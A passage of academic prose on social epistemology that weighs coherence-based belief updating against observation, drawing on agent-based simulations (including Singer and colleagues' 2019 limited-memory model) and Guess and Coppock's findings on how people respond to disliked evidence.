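The agents' rule is also stricter than Thagard's theory. They can reject 100 accurate observations because accepting them would make their beliefs less coherent, whereas data priority would give each observation some weight of its own. Guess and Coppock's participants did not behave like these agents either, since they moved their views towards evidence they disliked. The simulation therefore counts more against using coherence to veto new information than against weighing coherence together with observation.

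Coherence can divide a community through forgetting as well as through a veto on incoming news. In a 2019 model by Singer and colleagues, which Justin and Trpin describe, agents exchange reasons for and against a conclusion but can remember only a limited number. When an agent's memory is full, it prefers to forget a reason that conflicts with the view its reasons support overall. Singer and colleagues consider this a rational way to manage a limited memory, yet the agents split into groups that stay opposed. At least one group must be wrong, even though the agents share their reasons throughout.
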